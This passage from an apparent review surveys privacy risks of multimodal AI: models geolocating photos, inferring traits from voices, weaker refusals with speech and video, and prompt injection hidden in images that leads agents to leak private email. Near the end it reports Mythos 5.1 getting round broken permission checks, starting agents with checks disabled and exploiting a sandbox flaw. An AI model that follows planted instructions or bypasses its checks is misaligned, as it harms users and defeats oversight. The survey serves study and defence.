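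A stalker doesn't need the same standard of proof. If a model suggests three streets, he can check all three, and if it picks the wrong house, he will turn up at someone else's home. In 2019, The Times reported that a stalker had found the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka through a reflection in her eyes in a selfie, which took patience and skill. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, o3 recognised the Century City district of Los Angeles from buildings reflected in a sensor on a driverless car. Shi and colleagues cite an official estimate that 2.7 million people in the United States were stalked using technology in 2019.

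Shi and colleagues worked out where photographs were taken for less than 20 cents each. This low cost adds to the danger, as it does with the inferences from Reddit pictures. A government could try to do the same for every picture from a protest, which no team of analysts could have done by hand.

Privacy International's February 2026 report, *Nowhere to Hide?*, describes these dangers in more detail. The organisation wrote it with researchers from three universities, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project. Besides stalking and covert surveillance, the report covers discriminatory policing, particular threats to women, and companies that might sell locations inferred from their users' pictures. It also warns that people may speak and assemble less freely if any photograph can reveal where they were. It finds legal gaps in who is accountable for what these models do, and calls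 for a harmonised approach to assessing and reducing the risks.

Luo and colleagues say their results show models enabling violations of California's privacy law, which counts precise geolocation as sensitive personal information. But by their own account, the law's 1,850-foot rule covers location data derived from a device, such as a phone's GPS. A model guesses from the contents of a picture, so it is doubtful that the rule applies, however close the guess is. Other provisions fit better. California also counts a postal address as personal information, and European law does the same for location data, whatever the radius. Even then, it may be unclear who is responsible, since the person who asks, the company that runs the model and the site that hosts the picture all play a part. With an open-weight model, there may be no company involved when someone uses it to guess a location.

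### Refusing to answer

The simplest remedy is for models to refuse requests for a location. Luo and colleagues tested a written instruction that described the three risk levels and told the models not to locate pictures that fit them. The table shows how often each model still gave an address.

| Model | Level 3, before | Level 3, after | Harmless pictures, before | Harmless pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
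| o3 | 88% | 0% | 100% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 10% | 98% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 54% | 98% | 98% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro struck the best balance on these pictures, but it still answered 62% of the Level 1 requests, which show a person in a public place. o3 became safe mainly by refusing nearly everything. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4, used as an external filter, rated every request as safe, probably because neither a photograph of a house nor a question about its location looks harmful.

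*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that jailbreaks raised the share of location requests that commercial models answered to 100%. In ordinary use, models seldom refuse. Only two did in Bellingcat's October test. The commercial service GeoSeer turned down four photographs, and a Mistral model turned down one because it found too little information in the image.

Refusals can protect only against people using a model whose provider enforces them. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can change the model or its instructions.

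### Answering less precisely

Refusing every request to locate a photograph also stops a tourist from learning the name of a castle. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, ask instead whether models adjust the detail of their answers to the context. For each picture in their test set, VLM-GeoPrivacy, people judged how precise the answer should be.

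Chen and colleagues developed a way to make models follow the three levels of disclosure from that set (withhold, country or city, exact place). They first showed that models represent the right level better than they act on it. A simple classifier using Qwen2.5-VL's internal representation just before the model began its answer chose the right level for 58.8% of the pictures, while the model's answers matched the right level for only 39.9%.

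Their method averages the representations of pictures at each level and finds a single direction, a, along which the averages run from "exact place" to "withhold". For a new picture with representation h, it calculates

u = (h − h̄) · a

where h̄ is the average over all the pictures used to build the method. Two thresholds then divide the possible values of u into the three levels. If u is high, the method shifts the model's representations towards vaguer answers as it writes. If u is low, it shifts them towards more detail, and in the middle range it does nothing.

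| Model | Right level | Too precise | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, before | 39.9% | 23.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, after | 54.1% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5, before | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5, after | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2, before | 38.7% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.2, after | 54.3% | 28.0% | 17.7% |

The method can reduce both overly precise and overly vague answers, which a refusal cannot do. A written privacy policy cut Qwen2.5-VL's overly precise answers to 18.1% of the total but raised its overly vague ones to 42.4%. The improved models still choose the wrong level of precision more than 40% of the time, and more than a quarter of the answers from Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2 remain too precise. Ordinary fine-tuning worked better on those two models, leaving only 13.2% and 12.3% of their answers too precise.

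Chen and colleagues tested only fairly small open models, with up to 11 billion parameters. Like MMAligner, the method needs access to a model's internals, so only the developer can apply it to a closed model. The people most likely to misuse an open model would leave the method out.

### Editing the photograph before posting it

A user who can't rely on the model can change the picture instead. Blurring the obvious clues helps. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, apparently with about 20 pictures, blurring cut the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed within the legal radius from 50% to 25%, and o3's share from 47% to 7%. Random noise had less predictable effects. A moderate level made o3 misread the street sign "Edgewood" as "Englewood", which made its location guess less accurate. With more noise, o3 could no longer read the sign, so it used other clues and partly recovered the location.

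Shi and colleagues had more success with GeoShift, which replaces clues instead of removing them. A multimodal model chooses a false location with a similar climate and landscape, and an image editor then alters about three small details to match it. The share of pictures that Gemini 3 Flash placed within a kilometre of their true location fell from 25.71% to 3.81%, and its median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. For GPT-5-mini, the share fell from 16.95% to 2.48%, whereas removing the clues lowered it only to 10.86%.

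Casapu's picture of the road helps explain the gap. Without the signposts, the roof and the trees would still suggest northern Portugal or Galicia, and a guess between the two would be right about half the time. If someone replaced the signposts with Portuguese ones, all the clues would fit Portugal, which is the wrong country.

GeoShift costs about six cents and takes roughly half a minute per picture, but it has drawbacks. The edited photograph is false, which may not matter for a selfie but would ruin a picture someone later needs as evidence. The false location is also a real place, and a determined stalker might go there. In the strongest version, the user has to send the original picture and its true location to Google's models. Running an open model locally for the planning stage was less effective, and Gemini 3 Flash still located 9.33% of the pictures to within a kilometre. That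 version also still used Google's image editor.

Wang and colleagues avoid visible changes by making slight adjustments across the whole picture. They use GeoCLIP, a model that matches photographs to GPS coordinates, to identify the features that give the location away. Five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each placed fewer than 5% of the edited pictures within a kilometre of the correct location. This success on closed models is notable because Schaeffer and colleagues found that pictures optimised to break one model's refusals seldom work on other models. Spoiling a guess is probably easier than making a model say something specific. Hiding the region or country was harder and often required visible edits, because slight adjustments can't disguise obvious clues such as palm trees.

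Editing works only if the person who posts the picture does it, so bystanders such as the man at the café table have to rely on that person. Editing also can't help with the billions of photographs already online, which new models will be able to locate more precisely than the old ones could.

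## 2024 to 2026: what voices, background sound and video reveal

An audio recording can reveal where someone is, for example through a station announcement or the echo of a large hall. It also picks up people nearby and the voice of the speaker, which holds clues to the speaker's identity, age, accent and sometimes health. Models that process audio directly instead of a transcript can use these clues, and some can reproduce the voice.

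### Identifying and imitating speakers

GPT-4o accepts and produces speech directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company trained it to refuse requests to identify people by their voices. The model may still name a speaker whose words identify her, and it should recognise a famous quotation whoever reads it aloud. The deployed version refused 98% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 83% for an early version, and answered 83% of those it was supposed to answer, up from 70%. The card gives no separate score for attempts to get around the refusal, although such attempts made o1 less likely to refuse to name people in photographs.

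OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence, occupation or religion, on the grounds that sound alone can't support such conclusions. The model may describe an accent, which sound can plausibly reveal, if it hedges the answer. The share of correct responses under these rules rose from 60% to 84%. The score covers both rules, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were leaks or needless refusals.

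During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. This is a form of disclosure, and someone could use the copied voice to impersonate the user. OpenAI added a classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and stops the output if the voice departs from the preset ones. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure. Its precision in English was 96%, so about 4% of its alarms were false. The classifier is outside the model, so it protects users only in services that run it.

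### Traits inferred from a voice

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much 13 models can infer from a voice by asking them about eight traits across 22,064 recordings. Many of the recordings came from public lectures, and the researchers kept only labels stated outright in the speakers' official biographies or public records. For weight, health and some ages, they used existing research datasets.

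The researchers told the models to judge by the sound and ignore the words, but the models might have used the words anyway. A lecturer who mentions her doctoral thesis, for example, reveals her education. To check for this, the researchers also tested the models on transcripts alone. The best scores with transcripts were far below the best scores with recordings, so the successful inferences must have depended on the sound.

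The control is most convincing for accent. The paper's accent examples include words such as "Stella", "slabs" and "Wednesday", which match a standard passage that accent researchers ask people to read aloud. When everyone reads the same passage, the transcript can't reveal who has which accent.

The transcript control is less conclusive for other traits. Scores with transcripts fell below random guessing, which suggests that models often gave no usable answer, so the low scores don't prove that the words held no clues. A recording also captures more than the voice. One model that judged a speaker to have a doctorate cited the formal, academic setting as well as her tone.

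The table shows how often the models gave the right answer. A refusal counts as wrong.

| Trait | Open models, average | Closed models, average | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.89% | 65.94% | 96.44% |
| Health | 42.94% | 40.42% | 49.60% |
| Age | 30.51% | 20.03% | 50.32% |
| Social class | 26.63% | 25.34% | 47.16% |
| Accent | 25.90% | 28.11% | 54.05% |
| Income | 25.87% | 16.70% | 61.19% |
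| Weight | 25.02% | 15.87% | 43.77% |
| Education | 14.52% | 10.54% | 58.25% |

The models identified gender far more accurately than any other trait, and the open models refused fewer than 1% of requests to do so. But gender is also the easiest trait for any listener to recognize from a voice, so the user usually learns little from a correct answer about one recording. The accuracy matters more when someone uses a model to sort thousands of anonymous recordings.

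The health result is weaker than it looks, because no model scored above 50%. The recordings were of coughs, laughs, sighs and similar sounds, and the paper's examples label people either healthy or ill. If the two labels were equally common, random guessing would be right half the time.

The high scores for income and education need similar caution. Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the best score on both, while the other eight open models averaged only about 9% on education. But the same model had the worst score of all 13 on social class, at 8.02%. Social class and income are closely related, so a model that could really detect wealth in a voice should not do so badly on one of them.

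Wang and colleagues checked for lucky guessing by sending the models empty recordings to find their default answers. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's answers to real recordings differed greatly from its defaults, which suggests that it was using the sound. MERaLiON gave much the same spread of answers with or without a voice, so its 51.74% on income, the second-highest score, probably reflects a default answer that happened to suit the dataset.

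The closed models' lower averages come partly from refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini audio model refused every question about weight and 94.17% of those about income. It refused 65% of those about education but answered 20.66% of all the education questions correctly, which is about 59% of the ones it didn't refuse. As in MultiPriv, refusals can hide an ability the model still has. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent, refusing 61.12% of questions about income but only 1.55% of those about gender.

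### Step-by-step reasoning and privacy reminders

The researchers also had models describe the voice and reason step by step before answering. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy rose by 22.1 points on accent, 10.8 on income and 7.0 on education. Two other models got worse on some traits. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 13.7% for Kimi-Audio on income and by 23.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni on weight.

Neither fall can be a percentage-point drop from the main results, because Kimi-Audio scored only 1.98% on income there and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 19.13% on weight. The experiment must have used other baselines or reported relative changes, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The paper suggests that smarter models will inevitably become better tools for intruding on privacy, but its evidence comes largely from one model.

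A written reminder to respect privacy worked much better for some attributes than for others. Across six models, it raised the average refusal rate from 27.76% to 99.93% for income and from 5.15% to 57.96% for education. For accent the rate reached only 14.48%, and for gender it stayed at about 0.9%. The models may treat income as private because people write about it that way, whereas descriptions of voices routinely mention gender and accent.

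### Spoken secrets and background sound

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AudioTrust*, found a similar split between private details that people say aloud and traits that a model has to infer. They generated 600 conversations containing spoken details such as bank account numbers. To test inference, they mixed real speech with background sounds in 300 recordings and asked about traits such as age and ethnicity. The table shows how often models refused, with and without a written privacy reminder.

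| Model | Spoken details | With reminder | Inferred traits | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 29.99% | 63.77% | 9.02% | 12.12% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 92.00% | 99.67% | 6.67% | 20.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.36% | 96.44% | 1.00% | 3.33% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.00% | 1.17% | 0.33% | 0.00% |

One model, SALMONN, refused 48.33% of the questions about inferred traits. Without it, the average falls from 9.02% to about 6%. Li and colleagues suspect that models don't recognise inferred information as private, perhaps because their training emphasised words more than tone and background sound. The low refusal rate for spoken details is harder to judge, because someone who recorded her own call to the bank may have a good reason to ask for the account number.

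A model can also act on a trait without stating it. In another AudioTrust experiment, models made decisions about job applicants, students and borrowers from 20-second recordings that differed in features such as accent, emotion and background noise. The models averaged 0.261 on a fairness scale where 1 means equal treatment of all groups. GPT-4o Audio scored 0.926 on a related test of stereotypes but only 0.264 on decisions. The researchers made the decision scenarios extreme, so the scores may exaggerate the problem. Still, training a model to refuse questions about accent would not stop accent from influencing its loan decisions.

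Background sound can suggest how someone lives. Given a recording of people talking over the clink of dishes, Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred that the person enjoyed company and was "middle class or higher", though nothing in the clip could confirm either claim. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this example and introduces a test with 80 invented people, each represented by at least six clips of speech or everyday noise. A system combining an audio model with a language model inferred 12 traits and scored 86.7 out of 100 on average, with partial credit for near misses.

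The language model alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.6 when given transcripts and written descriptions of the sounds. Access to the recordings helped most with traits that affect speech, raising the score from 23.4 to 78.8 for accent and from 45.4 to 97.8 for health, but only from 83.5 to 87.5 for income and from 82.7 to 86.7 for education. The health score is much better than in HearSay, probably because this test included patients whose conditions, such as movement disorders, can change their speech.

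Experts chose many of the clips because they suggested a particular job, habit or income, so the score of 86.7 partly reflects how well the system recovered the experts' own associations, not how much an ordinary recording reveals. The system's lead over humans is also uncertain, because the comparison covered only three of the invented people. On those three, fifty participants scored 67.3 and the system scored 89.8. The audio models tested did not refuse simple requests for traits, whereas models often refuse similar requests about images.

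Masking the recordings with speech-like noise cut the system's average from 86.7 to 46.2. This could protect someone from a hidden microphone, but it also makes the speech hard for people to understand, so it wouldn't help in a phone call or voice message. Luo and colleagues conclude in their survey of audio models that research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences.

### Whether speech weakens refusals

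Voices and sounds may also affect refusals of harmful requests, as images do. OpenAI found almost no effect in GPT-4o when it converted its written safety tests into synthetic speech and scored transcripts of the model's spoken answers. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of cases with text and 93% with speech, and avoided needless refusals in 81% with text and 82% with speech. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech lacks much of the variety of real use. Testers did see safety weaken with background noise, echoes and interruptions, but OpenAI describes this evidence as anecdotal.

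In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in other models. They converted 972 harmful requests, 93 of them about violating privacy, into 24 forms that combine text, pictures, video and speech. For each form, they counted only the requests the model had understood, so that it wouldn't look safe merely because it misunderstood a request. The table shows their results for MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model, before and after training on VLGuard, the set of safety examples with pictures described earlier.

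| Form of request | Refused | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.52% | 15.62% | 5.62% |
| Speech and text | 38.71% | 49.75% | 16.87% |
| Picture of words and text | 28.29% | 62.32% | 13.56% |
| Picture of words, speech and text | 18.02% | 61.30% | 25.20% |

Speech tripled the rate of harmful answers, and pictures raised it even more. The safety training removed most of the harm from spoken requests, even though it contained no recordings. By contrast, ShiftDC, which tries to undo the distortion caused by pictures, lowered the rate of harmful answers to spoken requests only from 49.75% to 45.43%.

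The two findings are compatible. OpenAI converted the whole request to speech, while the spoken form in the table puts only the harmful phrase in the recording and leaves the rest as text. Splitting a request between two kinds of input may weaken refusals more than speaking all of it. The models also differ, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on text, images and sound together. Pan and colleagues also tested fully spoken requests, but their averages combine these with text-only, picture-only and video-only requests.

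Those averages show that more kinds of input usually mean more harmful answers, even in newer models. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.83% of requests with one kind of input, 19.76% with two and 27.54% with three. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with mixed inputs, at 9.34% for two kinds and 11.28% for three. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on text paired with noisy speech, giving harmful answers to 50.83% of requests. This supports OpenAI's anecdotal reports about noise.

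AudioTrust also tested spoken requests, including some in angry or sad voices. With GPT-4o as the judge, the five closed models resisted at least 97% of the requests in every category. With Qwen3 as the judge, some scores were lower, including 82.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one category. The test had no written versions of the same requests, so it can't show whether speech made any difference.

### Harmful requests about videos

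*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 1,132 generated ten-second videos with two requests. One stated the harm in words, and the other replaced the harmful phrase with a neutral reference to the video. Across 24 models, the rate of harmful answers rose from 39.1% when the text stated the harm to 67.2% when the model had to get it from the video. Both requests used the same video, so the increase comes from moving the harm out of the text. The test doesn't show the effect of adding a video to the same request.

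The increase was particularly large for requests about violating privacy, of which there were 96, judging by the percentages. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to five of them when the words stated the harm and to 56 when the video showed it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the numbers were two and 33. Privacy violations may be especially easy to overlook when the harm is in the video, because a request about "the person in the video" sounds ordinary.

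Liu and colleagues also found that videos led to more harmful answers than still images, by 8.6% on average. This could partly be because a model identifies the harm more easily from several frames and so gives a more useful answer. But that can't fully explain the results for LLaVA-Video-72B, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 52.0% with one frame to 72.0% with 64 even when the words stated the harm. The extra frames seem to have made it less likely to refuse.

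*V-DEAL* (2026) can separate these effects. It compares harmful requests sent as text alone with those accompanied by harmful video, and does the same for requests with harmless wording. It also counts refusals separately from safe answers.

### People in ordinary footage

Much less is known about what models reveal when someone uploads ordinary footage, such as a recording from camera glasses. Omni-SafetyBench and Video-SafetyBench measure responses to harmful requests, and their generated clips show no real person whose details could leak. Neither measures how often a model reads out an address from an envelope in view, infers a bystander's health from the way he walks, or recognises him in a second recording. Results for photographs and voices suggest that models could do some of this, but don't show how often it would happen with video.

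How much a model can disclose from footage depends partly on how many frames it receives. Suppose a name badge is legible for two seconds of a one-minute clip. A model that samples eight evenly spaced frames, one every 7.5 seconds, has about a 27% chance of receiving a frame that shows the badge legibly. With 64 frames, it receives about one per second, so at least one will show the badge. Sampling more frames to help a model follow a video will therefore also expose details that older models missed by chance.

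Footage with sound makes identity linkage easier. A friend might say a woman's name while her face is in view, and the model could then attach the name to everything else she says and does in the recording. MultiPriv tested this kind of linkage only with pictures and written records. Camera glasses also raise a consent problem, because the people around the wearer may not notice they are being filmed. A useful test would need footage of people who had agreed to take part, with questions asked by both the wearer and a stranger.

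## 2023 to 2026: instructions hidden in images and the private data AI agents can expose

Chatbots usually leak information because someone asked them a question, but an attacker can also cause a leak that the user never asked for by planting instructions in a picture or recording. In this attack, called prompt injection, a model follows instructions in the material it processes as if its user had given them. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker.

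### Why a picture can act as an instruction

A conventional program keeps its commands separate from its data, so a photo editor never carries out a sentence written on a road sign. A language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, and as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt injection*, nothing in that sequence marks one part as the developer's orders. Developers do label the system instruction and the user's message, and they train models to prioritize these over other material. But the model learns this priority only as a tendency, much as it learns to refuse, and no software enforces it.

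The tokens from a picture join the same sequence as the words, so the picture can influence the answer as a written instruction would.

Some images contain written instructions, which the model reads. This attack became possible as models got better at reading text in images. An attacker with access to a model's internals can instead adjust an image's pixels until the model gives a chosen answer, as with the images optimised to weaken refusals.

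### The first demonstrations with images and sounds

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, 2023) used optimised images and recordings to inject instructions into two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. One recording made PandaGPT, which accepts sound as well as images, produce a phishing message. One image made LLaVA talk like a pirate, and the model could still answer questions about the contents of an altered image. Simply adding written or spoken words to the input did not work on either model, but the researchers thought it might work on models trained to read text in images or understand speech.

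A planted instruction could affect a whole conversation because a chatbot processes the earlier messages again before each answer. Once the model's first reply contained the instruction, every later input contained it too.

These were proofs of concept with no reported success rates. The attacker needed access to the model's internals, and the user could see the instruction in the model's first reply. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also pointed out that cutting a chatbot off from the internet does not prevent such attacks, because users upload material from other people, such as a photograph in a job application. The harm was still limited to what the chatbot wrote, such as a phishing message, which has no effect unless the user acts on it.

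### What changes when the model can act

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a file system. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes one that looks at screenshots and uses a cursor and keyboard. Such an agent receives even ordinary web page text as part of an image, including any instructions an attacker has planted there.

Suppose the woman in the holiday photograph asks an agent to book a guesthouse for her next trip. She gives it access to her email, where it finds her travel dates. The agent then opens a guesthouse's web page, where an image contains a planted instruction. The instruction enters the model's input along with her request, and the agent follows both. It goes back to her email, opens a letter from her doctor and forwards it to a stranger. Then it books the room and reports that it has finished.

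The agent had permission for all of these actions. The woman never uploaded the letter or asked about it, and she may not find out about the leak unless she checks her sent mail. The leak violated contextual integrity because she had allowed the agent to read her email to book a room, and the attacker changed both the recipient and the purpose. A chatbot given the same image but no access to her mailbox could not have leaked the letter.

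Similar leaks have already been demonstrated. In February 2025, Willison (2025) described how the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Operator to open a website where the user was already logged in, copy the user's private email address and leak it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker extract data without any action by the user.

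Criminals have also begun planting instructions on live websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The attackers used text and sought money, so these cases don't show how common image-based attacks on private data are.

An agent can also leak information without an attacker. When OpenAI gave Operator 100 typical tasks before adding safeguards, it made 13 errors, one of which was sending an email to the wrong person.

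### How often agents follow planted instructions

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of shopping, travel, news, messaging and email sites. In each of the 306 test cases, the agent had a harmless task, such as summarising the news, and the site displayed an instruction to do a different, planted task. About three quarters of the planted tasks involved sending private information to an outsider. Three language models voted on whether the agent had completed the planted task, and their verdicts matched human labels 95% of the time.

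The table shows how often agents completed it. The first two agents could control a whole computer, while the others had only a browser.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
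| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The results for browser agents are weak evidence that instructions in an image can mislead a model, because the planted instructions were also in the page's code, which these agents could read as text. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't accept images, yet it completed at least 70% of the planted tasks on four of the five sites. The results for computer agents are better evidence because those agents worked from screenshots.

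The success rates probably understate the number of leaks. An attack counted as incomplete if the agent uploaded a private file but failed to delete the original as instructed, even though a copy had already left the computer.

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for the computer agents partly to Anthropic's training and an extra layer of protection, which the browser agents lacked. The results for Sonnet 3.7 only partly support this. The model did far better with Anthropic's system on the first three sites, but about the same on email and worse on Messenger. The two setups also used different test cases, and Messenger had only 13 for the computer agents and 10 for the browser agents.

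The user's task had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 96.67% of runs when it was asked to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when it was asked to summarise them. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send something looks more plausible when the agent is already writing and sending messages. If so, agents are easiest to mislead in jobs where they can both read private emails and send them to others.

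### Developers' results from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had each misled an earlier version. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Written instructions lowered this to 47%, and the final model, which also had extra training, was susceptible in 23%. Because OpenAI chose scenarios that were known to work, the figures don't show how often Operator would fail in everyday use or against new attacks. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures and considered only one truly concerning.

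In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a version of its o3 model, which was susceptible in 20% of the scenarios, down from 23%. With 31 scenarios, that is about one fewer failure, so it is not good evidence of improvement.

In Anthropic's later tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an agent operating a graphical interface without added safeguards followed the attacker's instructions 17.8% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 78.6% of the time when the attacker had 200. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, where the agent used text commands, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts. The tasks differed as well as the form of input, so this doesn't prove that screens caused the difference.

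Newer agents resist these attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. An agent that failed 1% of the time would still have more than a one in four chance of getting through 129 scenarios without a failure, so the browser result doesn't mean that the risk is zero.

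Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external test of prompt injection. Anthropic announced their successors in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections in outside material, according to Cross. It resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions. A failure rate of 2.87% per attack is low, but an agent may meet many attacks. If each one had an independent 2.87% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeded would be

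1 − 0.9713ⁿ

This reaches one half at 24 attacks. Real attacks are not independent, because a model that resists one may resist similar ones, but attackers can keep changing their methods until one works.

The results from different developers are not comparable, because the attacks, the number of attempts and the agents' tools differed. Even so, they make the success rates in VPI-Bench out of date for the best agents. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published when Opus 4.5 was released, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". The browser result for Opus 5 weakens that assessment, though it covers only the attacks tested.

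### Which defences still protect a misled agent

Training makes an agent less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it offers no protection once the agent follows one. Written warnings have the same limit and work less reliably. In VPI-Bench, adding a warning to the system prompt lowered the attack success rate for some combinations of model and site and raised it for others.

A separate detector can stop an agent that has already accepted the instruction. OpenAI's Operator agent has a second model that examines the screen and pauses the agent if it finds something suspicious. This detector caught 99% of 77 known attacks. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the detector's success rate from 79% to 99% in a day. OpenAI can therefore update the detector quickly, but the detector can miss many attacks until someone reports them.

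The detector wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, if only one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, there would be about 34 false alarms for every real attack. Users who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss all alarms.

A detector that examines the screen also processes the planted image, so the image could mislead it too. Cao and colleagues propose a second model that checks whether each action fits what the user asked for. If the user asked the agent to book a guesthouse, this model could flag an attempt to forward a doctor's letter, however the instruction reached the agent. Such a leak would be harder to catch if the agent were answering email, because that task involves sending messages.

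Asking the user to confirm an action can also prevent a leak. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of test cases that called for it, and the o3 version did so in 94%. OpenAI says confirmation removes most of the risk of the model accidentally giving out private data, and it found low remaining risk in a manual review of only nine scenarios. The confirmation tests covered risky actions in general, not just those an attacker had caused.

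Operator's model learned when to ask the user for confirmation, so it might not ask if it has been misled. Confirmation is more reliable if ordinary software holds every outgoing message until the user approves it, but the user still has to notice the problem. In an example OpenAI presents as a successful defence, Operator asks before opening a link in a suspicious email, but wrongly tells the user that she sent the email and requested the task. A user who trusted that description might approve. She would be more likely to notice a leak if the software showed her the actual recipient and attachment instead of the agent's summary.

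On email sites, Operator also pauses when the user stops watching or leaves the page. The pause doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack, but the user still has to recognise a harmful action in time and loses much of the benefit of handing over the task.

Limiting what an agent can access is the most dependable way to protect its user when the model is misled, because the agent can't leak data it can't reach. When OpenAI released Operator, Willison recommended starting a new session for each task so that the agent would not still be logged in to websites from earlier tasks. This would have prevented the leak in Rehberger's demonstration if the task itself had not required the login.

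The woman booking a guesthouse could type in her travel dates instead of giving the agent access to her mailbox. If the agent needed one email, she could give it a copy. The agent could still leak the dates, but not the doctor's letter. An agent that sorts her mail needs broader access, so limiting what it can send is more useful. The software could let it read and label messages but not send them, follow links or upload files. Blocking email alone would not be enough if the agent could still enter the same information on a web page.

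These limits work only if the agent cannot get around them. Mythos 5.1 has worked around broken permission checks or started other agents with the checks disabled. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and says the model was trying to complete the user's task. During outside testing, the model also used a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Keeping private files on a separate system, with no login available to the agent, would protect them even if the agent's environment had such a flaw.
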